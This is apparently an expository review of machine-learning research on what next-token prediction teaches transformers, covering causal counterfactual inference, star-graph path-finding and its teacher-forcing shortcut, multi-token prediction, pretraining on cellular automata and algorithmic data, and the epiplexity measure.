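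A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose X was 1 and Y was 3. Then U must have been 1, because 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If X had been 2 and everything else had stayed the same, Y would have been 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This differs from the average of 4 because it uses the value of U inferred from the actual outcome.

In general, data about one level do not determine the answers to questions at a higher level. For example, if X and Y rise together, X may be influencing Y or Y may be influencing X. This is another form of underdetermination, and Pearl's argument depends on it.

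Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested the claim on a 12-layer transformer. They created causal models with four variables, where each variable is a weighted sum of the variables before it, plus a constant and random noise. The six weights and four constants in each model can each be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models. The network had to learn about all of them from text in a simple made-up language.

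The text contained two kinds of string. A data string named a causal model, described up to two interventions and listed the resulting values, including the noise. An inference string named a model and listed some observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answers. The names were arbitrary four-letter codes that contained no information about the models. For 1,000 randomly chosen models, the network received data strings but no inference strings.

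After training, the network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for models with inference strings. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.237. The network can't have memorised the answers, because it had no counterfactual examples for these models. It must have worked out from the data strings how the variables were related, then used those relationships in an inference procedure it had learned from other models.

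Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models in the network's activations. From about the fifth of the 12 layers, linear probes identified many of the causal models' weights more often than the 33% expected by chance. The probes read one of the constants almost perfectly, but their accuracy never rose above about 77% for most of the other quantities. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it probably also stored some of this information in a form that the probes could not read.

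To test whether the network used the representation, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one weight as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then matched those for a causal model with that change. But in the example they describe, they edited the third layer, where the probe had identified that weight only about 40% of the time, so the edit is less convincing evidence than the answers about the 1,000 models.

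This network recovered far more of the process behind its data than the orbit network did, and the training text accounts for much of the difference. The orbit data contained only positions, which the orbit network could predict without computing forces. The causal text described interventions, whose results depend on which variable influences which. It also contained worked counterfactuals for 58,049 of the models, so the network had to learn counterfactual inference to reduce its loss. It then applied the procedure to other models of the same kind without worked examples for them, which is a smaller step than discovering counterfactual reasoning from data alone. Having many models may also have helped, as more diverse data did in the ABA task.

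Vafa and colleagues gave their network the correct forces only in fine-tuning, after it had learned to predict orbits. Fine-tuning for the final force test used 640,000 sequences, counting repeats. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network trained on about 174 million inference strings, mixed with data strings from the beginning. Their causal models were also simpler than Newton's law, because they involved only addition and subtraction. For a closer comparison, researchers could include the forces for most solar systems from the start of training, then test whether the network predicts the forces in the rest.

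Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue that ordinary text resembles their training data in that it describes people intervening in the world and drawing conclusions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice eats a cake and considers what to do if it makes her larger or smaller. A language model can therefore learn from experiments described in text even though it does none of its own.

But next-token prediction also rewards using clues that are not causes. A wet street is good evidence that it has rained, although wetting the street would not make it rain. *CausalNTP* (2026) reports, from a theoretical argument and experiments, that always listing causes before their effects in the training text is not enough for a network to learn to predict from causes alone. Whichever order the researchers used in training, predictions got worse when the order was different at test time. They proposed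 changing the training objective.

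## Path-finding in graphs, where next-token training can fail

The orbit and Othello networks predicted their next tokens almost perfectly, even where they had not recovered the process behind the data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple puzzle on which next-token training doesn't reach that accuracy. The network has to find a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). After training, it fails on new graphs of exactly the same kind as those it trained on.

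### A star with five arms

In a star graph, several arms lead out from a central node. Here is one with five arms and node 7 at the centre:

- 7 → 31 → 4 → 88 → 52
- 7 → 60 → 19 → 2 → 45
- 7 → 13 → 77 → 36 → 9
- 7 → 94 → 58 → 21 → 70
- 7 → 26 → 83 → 11 → 65

The network receives the 20 edges in random order, each as a pair of numbers with the node nearer the centre first. It then receives the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. If the goal is 52, the network has to write 7, 31, 4, 88, 52. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so the network can't learn which ones go together.

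The easiest solution is to work backwards. Only one edge leads into 52, and it comes from 88. The only edge into 88 comes from 4, and the only edge into 4 comes from 31. Three lookups therefore show that the path starts with 31. Working forwards is harder, because five edges lead out of 7 and the network would have to follow each arm to its end.

But the way the network trains makes most of this work unnecessary. When a language model generates text, it continues from its own earlier output. During training, it instead continues from the correct preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing. When the network has to predict 4, its input already contains 31, so it can find the answer by looking for the edge that begins with 31. The same lookup gives 88 after 4 and 52 after 88, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed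 to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut doesn't work for the first step, because 7 begins five different edges. A network that has learned only the shortcut will give each of the five neighbours a probability of 1/5, for a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Its loss on the later steps is close to zero, so nearly all its remaining loss on new graphs comes from the one step that requires planning.

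Gradient descent has difficulty learning the plan because a partly correct plan doesn't lower the loss. Suppose the network could use any of ten kinds of lookup for each of the three backward steps, and only one kind is right. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, one finds 31 and the other 999 do no better than guessing, so the loss doesn't show which combinations are nearly right. The later nodes could have provided that information, since finding 88 takes one backward lookup and finding 4 takes two. But the network already predicts those nodes with its forward lookup, so predicting them no longer trains the backward one.

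Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that such a search takes exponentially long under certain assumptions. They acknowledge that the proof may not cover their own puzzle, because its backward steps are all the same. A network biased towards repeating one lookup would have only ten possibilities to try.

### Errors in generation and errors in training

A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well, so a program that checked the output and went back to correct mistakes could recover much of what the model had learned.

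Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training itself can fail. If teacher forcing keeps the network from learning how to choose the first step, a checking program cannot recover a good plan from it. The star graph separates this failure from accumulated errors because the mistake comes at the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed the rest of the path with high accuracy, even on paths of length 40.

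They trained three networks on 200,000 star graphs: a small transformer with random initial weights, a GPT-2 Large already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. The table shows how often each network wrote the whole path correctly on new graphs with five arms and five nodes per path.

| Network | Standard training | Path written backwards | Correct path hidden |
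|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

With standard training, all three networks chose the right arm about one time in five, and about half the time when there were only two arms, which is no better than guessing. They could still reproduce the training paths perfectly, which means they had memorised the first steps. The fixed-role shortcut in the ABA task worked on new prompts like those in training, but the shortcut learned here fails as soon as the network has to start a path itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the smaller networks for up to 500 epochs to rule out a late improvement like grokking.

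They also tested directly for the shortcut by giving each network a random neighbour of the centre as if it were the correct first step. On the five-arm graphs, the networks then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

In the second condition, the networks had to write the path from the goal to the centre. Every step is then a single lookup, and all three networks learned the task. In the third condition, a meaningless token replaced each node of the correct path in the input, so the networks had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned to do this, starting with the nodes near the goal, which suggests it worked backwards. The other two networks could not even fit the training data.

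The shortcut could have caused the failure by interfering with learning the first step, or by keeping the model from using the later steps to learn it. To find out which, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, where the shortcut can't be used. The model was right 18.9% of the time. The first step is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut causes the failure by keeping the model from learning it through the later steps.

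### Small changes that make the puzzle learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five. He also proved that a standard transformer can represent a solution. The program he wrote to prove it is complicated because information in these transformers flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network needs one rule for when an edge comes before the next edge of its arm in the list and another for when it comes after.

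Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to teach the puzzle to small transformers. He generated new graphs throughout training, so that the networks couldn't memorise them, and put the goal before the list of edges. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But networks could learn small versions of the task after any one of these further changes:

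- He hid or replaced some of the correct nodes in the network's input.
- He sometimes named a node in the middle of an arm as the goal.
- He mixed arms of different lengths in the training data.
- He trained the network on graphs with extra branches and tested it on stars.

The second change shows most clearly why these changes work. If the goal is sometimes 4 instead of 52, the network can find the first node with one backward lookup, and if the goal is 88, it needs two. It can learn the short problems first and extend the method to longer ones. The forward-lookup shortcut remains available throughout, so preventing it isn't necessary as long as the data include easier versions of the hard step.

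Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is about planning. In another experiment, he had the network list the first and last node of every arm before it wrote the path. This requires tracing each arm through the shuffled edges but not choosing one. Yet only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. He concludes that next-token prediction is sufficient for this puzzle and that the failure is unlikely to be as severe on more complex tasks.

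His evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. All his methods stopped working as the graphs grew, although the largest had only five arms or paths of 15 nodes. He cites other researchers who used more varied graphs and had similar trouble with larger ones. He also acknowledges he can't explain why the easier versions are necessary.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the problem extends to stories. A novelist may need to decide how a conflict will end before writing its beginning, but a network trained on the finished text processes the beginning first. They suspect it would learn to make endings fit whatever came before, and never learn to write beginnings that prepare for a chosen ending. This is untested. The analogy is also loose, because the star-graph prompt includes the goal, so only one first step is correct, whereas the start of a novel usually leaves many endings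 possible.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Another remedy is to change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs that predict tokens beyond the next one. Developers can discard these outputs after training and generate text one token at a time as usual. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model released in 2024, was trained with a version of this method. Reinforcement learning is another option, though Bachmann and Nagarajan question whether it could help a network that almost never produces a correct plan.

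Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token training on star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one more token ahead raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

To explain the difference, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. One of their prompts lists the edges 3 7, 6 0, 7 2 and 3 6, followed by the goal, 0, and the centre, 3. The network has to continue with 6 and then 0.

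With multi-token prediction, the network also has to predict 0 while it is still at the final 3. This is easy, because 0 comes immediately before that 3. The first layer therefore learns to fetch the preceding token at every position. In the edge "6 0", this brings 6 to the position of 0. At the final 3, the second layer takes the 0 that the first layer has fetched, finds the other 0 in the list of edges, and retrieves the 6 stored there, which is the answer. The network has taken one step back from the goal, whereas an induction head takes a step forwards.

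Next-token training pushes the first layer away from the backward method. At the start, the second layer spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, so the first layer can lower the loss only by attending more to places where the answer, 6, might be. The token before the final 3 is always the goal and never the answer, so gradient descent reduces the attention to the preceding token that the backward method needs. The loss for the second token ahead avoids this problem because, in this model, its gradient reaches the first layer without passing through the untrained second layer.

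The proof depends on connecting the extra output directly to the first layer, which Huang and colleagues did after seeing a similar pattern in trained weights. It also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. However, the team found the same backward attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on star graphs with five arms and five nodes per path.

Longer paths may also become learnable for the reason Frydenlund gives. In the first example, the second token after 4 is the goal. The second token after 31 is 88, one step back from the goal, and the second token after 7 is 4, two steps back. The extra predictions therefore include easier versions of the problem, although the network could also get from 31 to 88 with two forward lookups.

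Multi-token prediction has benefits beyond preventing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, where knowing the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. On Countdown, where the network has to combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions, it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

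Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a minimal linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which was in neither path. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A strengthened A's links to both.

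### How later tokens affect earlier predictions

Even with ordinary next-token training, networks learn features that don't help with the immediate next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three routes by which the loss can produce a feature at a given position:

- In direct learning, the feature helps to predict the next token.
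- In pre-caching, a later position uses the feature through attention, so the loss at that later position changes what the network computes earlier.
- In circuit sharing, the feature is useful at some other position, and the network computes it here too because it uses the same weights everywhere.

To test the last two, Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with a random first part. The second part consisted of whichever tokens had most often followed the token A in the first part. Recording which tokens follow an A doesn't help the network predict the next token in the first part, because that token is random, but they found with probes that the network still recorded this. When they blocked the gradients that pass from later positions to earlier ones, the network could not learn the task. Using separate weights for the two parts, which prevents circuit sharing, also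 made the feature harder to read.

The same analysis helps explain why Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks confused boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues separated squares that affect the legal next moves from squares that don't, and estimated how much each route contributed to the network's representation of them. On their scale, the combined influence was between 12 and 19 for squares that affect the next moves and between 4 and 10 for the others. For the second group, direct learning had no clear effect, and most of the influence came from circuit sharing. The network therefore learns about the whole board, but training does less to improve its representation of squares that don't yet affect the legal moves.

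So next-token training can reward a network for looking more than one token ahead. In a star graph, losses later in the path can also affect what the network computes at the first position. But they would teach it to trace the arm backwards only if this improved the later predictions, which it doesn't do once the forward lookup works.

### Training on every token or only on the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan calculated the loss only on the path, not on the list of edges before it. Language models usually train on all the text, including questions and background facts that nobody could predict exactly. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, found that training on all the text works better for reasoning tasks than training only on the answers.

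They trained networks with the same design as the 125-million-weight GPT-2, starting from random weights so that earlier training on text could not affect the comparison. One group was trained to predict every token, and the other only the answer. Each example in PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, states some facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The networks trained only on answers learned faster at first but levelled off at about 80%, while those trained on every token eventually reached 100%.

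The difference also appeared on questions absent from the training data. On problems that required one step of inference, training on every token gave nearly 100% accuracy, and training only on answers gave about 70%. Lin and colleagues used one-step problems because both methods struggled with two steps. In another experiment, the training data always paired a given question with the same answer, and the test changed the facts so that the answer was reversed. Networks trained only on answers did well at first, then began to memorise the question-answer pairs and ignore the facts. Networks trained on every token kept the general rule for much longer.

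Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage to noise from trying to predict unpredictable words, which they say discourages overfitting much as dropout does. Another possibility is that predicting the facts teaches the network something about how the statements relate, which helps it predict the answer. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The advantage of training on every token largely disappeared in text classification, and there was almost none when fine-tuning models that had already learned from text. The advantage also doesn't contradict the star-graph result, because in PrOntoQA both groups could learn something useful from the answers alone.

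### What gradient descent needs besides a reward

The data and capacity premises both hold for the star graph, because working out the path would reduce the loss by 2.32 bits and a transformer can represent the method. That reduction is nearly all of the loss that remains on new graphs, whereas the reduction in the detective novel was a tiny share of the total loss. Standard training still doesn't find the method. The search premise can therefore fail even when a method would greatly reduce the loss, if there are no smaller improvements along the way.

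Ordinary text probably provides many such improvements, since it contains short arguments and plans as well as long ones. Failure on the star graph is therefore weak evidence that language models can't learn to plan from text. It is stronger evidence that they don't always learn a computation that would lower their loss. Even when Frydenlund's training data included easier versions of the puzzle, his networks learned the method only for small graphs.

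## Training on cellular automata and other meaningless data

Text written by people demonstrates reasoning, so a network may learn to reason by learning to continue it. If hard prediction is enough by itself, a network should also gain something from data that contain no reasoning. Researchers have tested this by training networks on meaningless patterns and symbol sequences that simple programs generate. They then train the networks on something else, usually text, and check whether the first stage helped. If it did, that supports the transfer premise and convergence across tasks, which most of the experiments so far could not test.

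### Patterns from simple rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the cells near it. In an elementary cellular automaton, the grid is a single row and each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next value to each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

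Under rule 54, a cell changes if at least one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose the first row contains a single 1:

0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0

The cells on either side of the 1 change, because each has a neighbour that is 1. The middle cell has no such neighbour, so it stays as it is:

0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0

Now all three middle cells have a neighbour that is 1, so they change to 0. The cells just outside them change to 1:

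0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0

Every later row follows just as mechanically. Yet from a random first row, rule 54 produces small structures that travel along the row and collide. The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by how they behave from random starts. Class I rules settle into a uniform row, class II rules produce repeating patterns, and class III rules produce chaos. Class IV rules, such as 54 and 110, produce complex structures.

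Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained networks with a modified GPT-2 design on these automata, one rule per network. Each network received successive rows, 100 cells wide, and predicted the row one step or five steps ahead. The researchers then froze each network's layers and trained only new input and output layers on three other tasks. In two of them, shapes on a grid changed according to a pattern, and the network predicted the next grid. The shapes changed only in colour in the easy version, but also turned and moved in the hard one. The third task was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players.

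Most of the networks eventually solved the shape puzzles, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly each reached 80% accuracy. Networks trained on rules with more complex patterns learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. Class IV rules gave the best results in chess. Some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results in chess and on the hard puzzles. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, and conjectured that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

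Their evidence supports a much weaker claim. The frozen layers had never processed a chess move, so if they helped, something general had transferred. But networks trained on the dullest rules generally solved the puzzles too, only more slowly. Under any rule, a table with eight entries predicts the next row perfectly. Rule 150, for example, makes a cell 1 whenever an odd number of the three cells above it are 1. So when Zhang and colleagues suggest that some chaotic rules may be too random to predict, that can't be true of the next row.

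Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this simple solution exists. But they found that networks trained on more complex patterns gave more attention weight to earlier rows, even though the current row is enough to make the prediction. They interpret this as a sign that the networks learned more elaborate solutions than they needed. However, attention weights alone don't show what a network computes, so it remains unclear why complex rules helped.

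### A short first stage before text

In 2026, four groups each trained a network first on data of this kind and then on ordinary text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used automata on a two-dimensional grid. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal proofs. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) used operations on a simulated memory and examined how long the effects last.

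| Work | First-stage tokens | Largest model (weights) | Tokens of text, maths or code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 164 million | 3 billion | 4–98 billion |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2–10 million in the main experiments | 1.3 billion | 0.7–10.5 billion |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 254 million | about 100 billion |
| Shinnick and colleagues | about 1% of the text | 360 million | 2.7–7.2 billion |

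Lee's automata run on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, which computes each cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block around it. Each 2 × 2 block of cells is one token, and a training sequence holds about 50 successive grids. Every sequence has a new rule, so memorising rules is of little use, and the model being trained has to work out the current rule from the earlier grids. The researchers used only sequences that gzip, a file-compression program, could not shrink to less than half their size.

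They then kept the network's weights, apart from the input and output layers, and trained it on web text, mathematics or code. These networks typically ended with a perplexity 4–6% lower than networks that started from random weights, which needed 1.3–1.6 times as much data to reach the same level. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a 6% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.09 bits per token. The gain is modest, but the amount of automaton data was less than 2% of the amount of web text.

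Automata also worked better than text as the first stage of training. Even when Lee and colleagues first trained a comparison network on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, almost ten times the amount of automaton data, the automaton network finished with a perplexity 5% lower. They suggest that a network starting on text learns mostly shallow local patterns, whereas every automaton sequence requires a network to infer a rule. They also point out that each automaton sequence follows a different rule, while text is repetitive.

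Jiang and colleagues needed even less data. They first trained networks on 2.1 million tokens from simple algorithms, 0.3% as much data as the web text that followed. The networks then reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text. Networks trained on code in the second stage needed 67% of the code, and those trained on mathematical exercises needed 86% of the exercises, after a first stage of 10.4 million tokens. Adding more algorithmic data did not always help.

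These savings may shrink as training continues. Cheng and colleagues found that training first on formal proofs lowered perplexity from 11.18 to 11.07, or about 0.014 bits per token, after about 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on algorithms like Jiang's lowered it slightly less. Lee's largest network kept its 6% advantage through 98 billion tokens, but it had almost 12 times as many weights as Cheng's, so it was trained on only about 33 tokens per weight, compared with more than 400 in Cheng's experiment.

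A first stage of training could also help simply by giving the weights a convenient size, even if the network learned nothing general. Jiang and colleagues tested this in small networks by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and accuracy fell sharply. Shuffling the tokens in the training sequences also removed the benefit. In a similar test by Shinnick and colleagues, networks with shuffled weights learned somewhat better than those with ordinary random weights, but much worse than those with intact weights. Weight size therefore seems to explain some but not most of the benefit.

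### Where the benefit is stored

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network to random values after the automaton stage and then trained it on text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. Resetting the feed-forward layers made almost no difference for code and helped for web text, apparently because those layers had stored patterns specific to automata.

They also found that the trained networks had 22 times as many heads with the attention pattern of an induction head as untrained networks did. This is better evidence of convergence across tasks than the resemblance between language models, because these networks had never processed text. However, the researchers tested only where the heads attend, not whether the heads raise the logit of the token they attend to.

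Jiang and colleagues agree that attention layers matter most for pure code, but found that for ordinary text, keeping only the feed-forward layers from the first stage worked better than keeping only the attention layers. With feed-forward layers alone, a network needed 42% of the usual web text to reach the normal loss, compared with 55% when it kept everything from the first stage. This is puzzling because many researchers think feed-forward layers store facts, and lists of random symbols contain no facts about the world.

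The two groups' results don't necessarily conflict, because they used different data and ran different tests. Inferring a new rule from earlier grids may train attention more than sorting does. Lee and colleagues reset one component at a time, while Jiang and colleagues kept one and reset the others, and the two tests could give different answers if the components depend on each other. The results do rule out the idea that the same part of the network always carries the transferable skill.

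### Which skills transfer

To find out what each kind of data teaches, Jiang and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on it and then on simple tasks, with no text in between. In the retrieval task, the network received 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of one of them. In reversed addition, it wrote the sum starting from the units, so that carries ran in the direction of writing. Accuracy is in per cent:

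| First stage | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates, all layers kept | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing duplicates, only attention kept | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Rule 110, all layers kept | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from removing duplicates, feed-forward from rule 110 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

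Training first on removing duplicates taught the attention layers something very useful for retrieval, but the feed-forward layers trained alongside them almost cancelled the benefit. It also made reversed addition much worse. Training first on Rule 110 improved reversed addition but didn't help retrieval. Each kind of data taught particular operations, which helped or interfered depending on the next task. A single general ability would probably have had more similar effects across tasks. Some of these operations seem separate enough to combine, since a network assembled from two others did well on all four tasks (last row).

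Tests on natural language also gave uneven results. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 1.6 billion weights on school mathematics problems and allowed 32 attempts at each. The automaton stage raised the share of problems solved at least once from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of language and reasoning tasks, it raised the score with four attempts from 25.9% to 36.5%. It produced no significant improvement on HumanEval, a programming test.

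Training first on formal proofs affected skills more than perplexity. Cheng and colleagues built proofs from 247 patterns of inference, such as modus ponens, which derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. The network received the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and predicted the next step. After it was then trained on text, it averaged 87.4% on 17 tasks involving word forms, reading and combinations of simple operations. The average was 77.3% for a network trained only on text, 80.3% for one trained first on nested brackets and similar sequences, and 76.8% for one trained first on sorting and similar algorithms.

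The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one network with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which may have favoured such networks somewhat. Unlike automata, the proofs also involve reasoning, because each step demonstrates a valid inference even though the symbols are meaningless. The result is therefore weaker evidence that difficulty alone is enough. The algorithms were a closer test of that, and here they made no overall difference to skills.

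Shinnick and colleagues connected training on stack operations with reasoning that combines several facts. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. If a program stores A, stores B, removes an item and stores C, the stack contains A and C. The network had to predict the final contents after a long series of operations. It then trained on text and finally on questions that require several facts. Some of these questions form a chain, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Others compare facts, such as which of two people is older.

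For the model with 135 million weights, the stack stage raised the score on the MuSiQue test, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, from 38.1 to 42.0. It raised the scores on two other tests by 2.2 and 0.9 points. The improvement was consistent on questions that require a chain of facts, but there was no clear effect on questions that compare or merge facts. The networks with and without the stack stage predicted text about equally well, so networks with the same loss can differ in how readily they learn to reason. This is a problem for any argument that uses loss alone to measure reasoning.

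In another artificial task from the same paper, ten items form a circle and the network receives the links in random order. It has to name the item up to four steps ahead without writing the ones in between. After stack training and training on text, a small network learned to do this almost perfectly, while one trained beforehand only on text still failed on four steps. As in the star graph task, whether gradient descent found a chain of lookups depended on what else the network had learned.

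### When the first stage has to come

The effect of the same stack data depended heavily on timing. Shinnick and colleagues inserted the stack training before the text training, at three points during it, or after it. It helped most before, less during, and not at all after. When the stack training came last, the highest learning rate they tried lowered the MuSiQue score to 23.6, probably because the stack training damaged what the network had learned from text. At the lowest rate the score was 37.9, slightly below the score without any stack training.

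When the stack data came first, the advantage remained at every stage of text training that the researchers tested, up to 2.7 billion tokens. Cheng's results suggest that a first stage can affect skills for much longer. Shinnick and colleagues think early training changes the network's inductive bias, so it learns different things from the same text. This explanation fits the evidence, but they have not identified a mechanism for it inside the network.

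None of these experiments produced a network that reasoned about ordinary questions after training only on meaningless data. That would hardly be possible, because such data contains no information about what words mean. Some networks learned new tasks without any text. Zhang's networks solved shape puzzles, Jiang's small networks learned retrieval and addition, and a small network trained on stacks learned the circle task directly. But each of them needed training on the task itself, even if only in its input and output layers.

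Lee's automaton networks come closer, since every new sequence requires inferring an unfamiliar rule. But a network can predict well without finding the process behind its data, as the orbit networks showed, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether theirs had recovered the rules.

### Epiplexity

Complex automata and stack operations helped, while uniform patterns and some chaotic ones did not. A theory that explains these differences has to distinguish structure that a network can learn from randomness that it can't. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the amount of structural information that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

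The definition starts with a time limit T and considers every program that can calculate the probability of some data X, and generate samples like X, within that limit. For each program P, one adds its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits by which the data surprise it. The best program, P*, is the one with the smallest total:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|

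H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

E is the average over the data the source might produce. S_T is the epiplexity, or how much the learner has to store to predict the data as well as it can. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the learner still can't predict.

For a string of a million zeros, a very short program predicts every digit with certainty, so epiplexity and entropy are both close to zero. For a million coin tosses, the best program is also very short, because it only has to assign each outcome a probability of 1/2. Epiplexity is again close to zero because the tosses contain no pattern to learn. But their entropy is a million bits, which makes them as hard to predict as a string of that many binary outcomes can be.

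A complex automaton lies between these extremes. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later under rule 15, 30 or 54. All three rules are equally short. Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has only moved sideways. The networks learned this almost at once, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour, but reverses the value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The networks made no progress on it, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

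Unlimited time would remove most of this difference, because a short program could apply any of the rules 48 times. Measures that ignore running time, such as Solomonoff's, therefore don't capture it. Finzi and colleagues argue that a network without enough computation to do this must learn about the structures that rule 54 produces, including how they move and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program than the rule itself. Networks trained to work through the intermediate rows instead did worse at first, but above a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better. The estimated epiplexity also dropped, probably because these networks had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

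"Hard in the right way" can therefore mean high epiplexity for a particular learner. The data must be too costly to predict by brute force, but contain regularities that the learner can find and use. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a network's loss during training, as the area between the loss curve and its final level:

S ≈ Σ (loss on batch i before training on it − loss of the final network on batch i)

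For coin tosses, the curve never falls, so the area is zero. For a constant string, the curve falls immediately, so the area is small. The area is large only when the curve falls far and takes a long time to do so. This estimate is rough and typically several times higher than a stricter method's, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than producing it, and epiplexity also gives a way to measure this effect. Finzi and colleagues built a simple case from random sequences made up of eight symbols, in which each symbol determines the probabilities for the next. They gave a network the probabilities of what follows some symbols and hid the rest. The program that generated the sequences only had to look up probabilities, but the network also learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity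 was higher when some of the probabilities were hidden than when all or none were, because the network then had to both look up probabilities and estimate them.

### What high epiplexity does not guarantee

Epiplexity measures how much a network learns from data, but Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. They trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised epiplexity, since the network had to infer how the position had arisen. Networks trained on this format were better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

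They also estimate that web text has more epiplexity than chess games or images. More than 99% of the information in their image data is randomness, such as the exact values of pixels. This may help explain why training on text transfers so widely, although text, unlike images, also contains descriptions of many tasks.

Finzi and colleagues cite Zhang's automaton results in support of their measure, but the experiments are only loosely comparable. Finzi and colleagues found high epiplexity for rule 54 when predicting 48 steps ahead, whereas Zhang's networks predicted only one or five. For one-step prediction, every rule's eight-entry table is a short, fast program, so epiplexity should be low for all the rules and can't explain why networks trained on complex ones did better.

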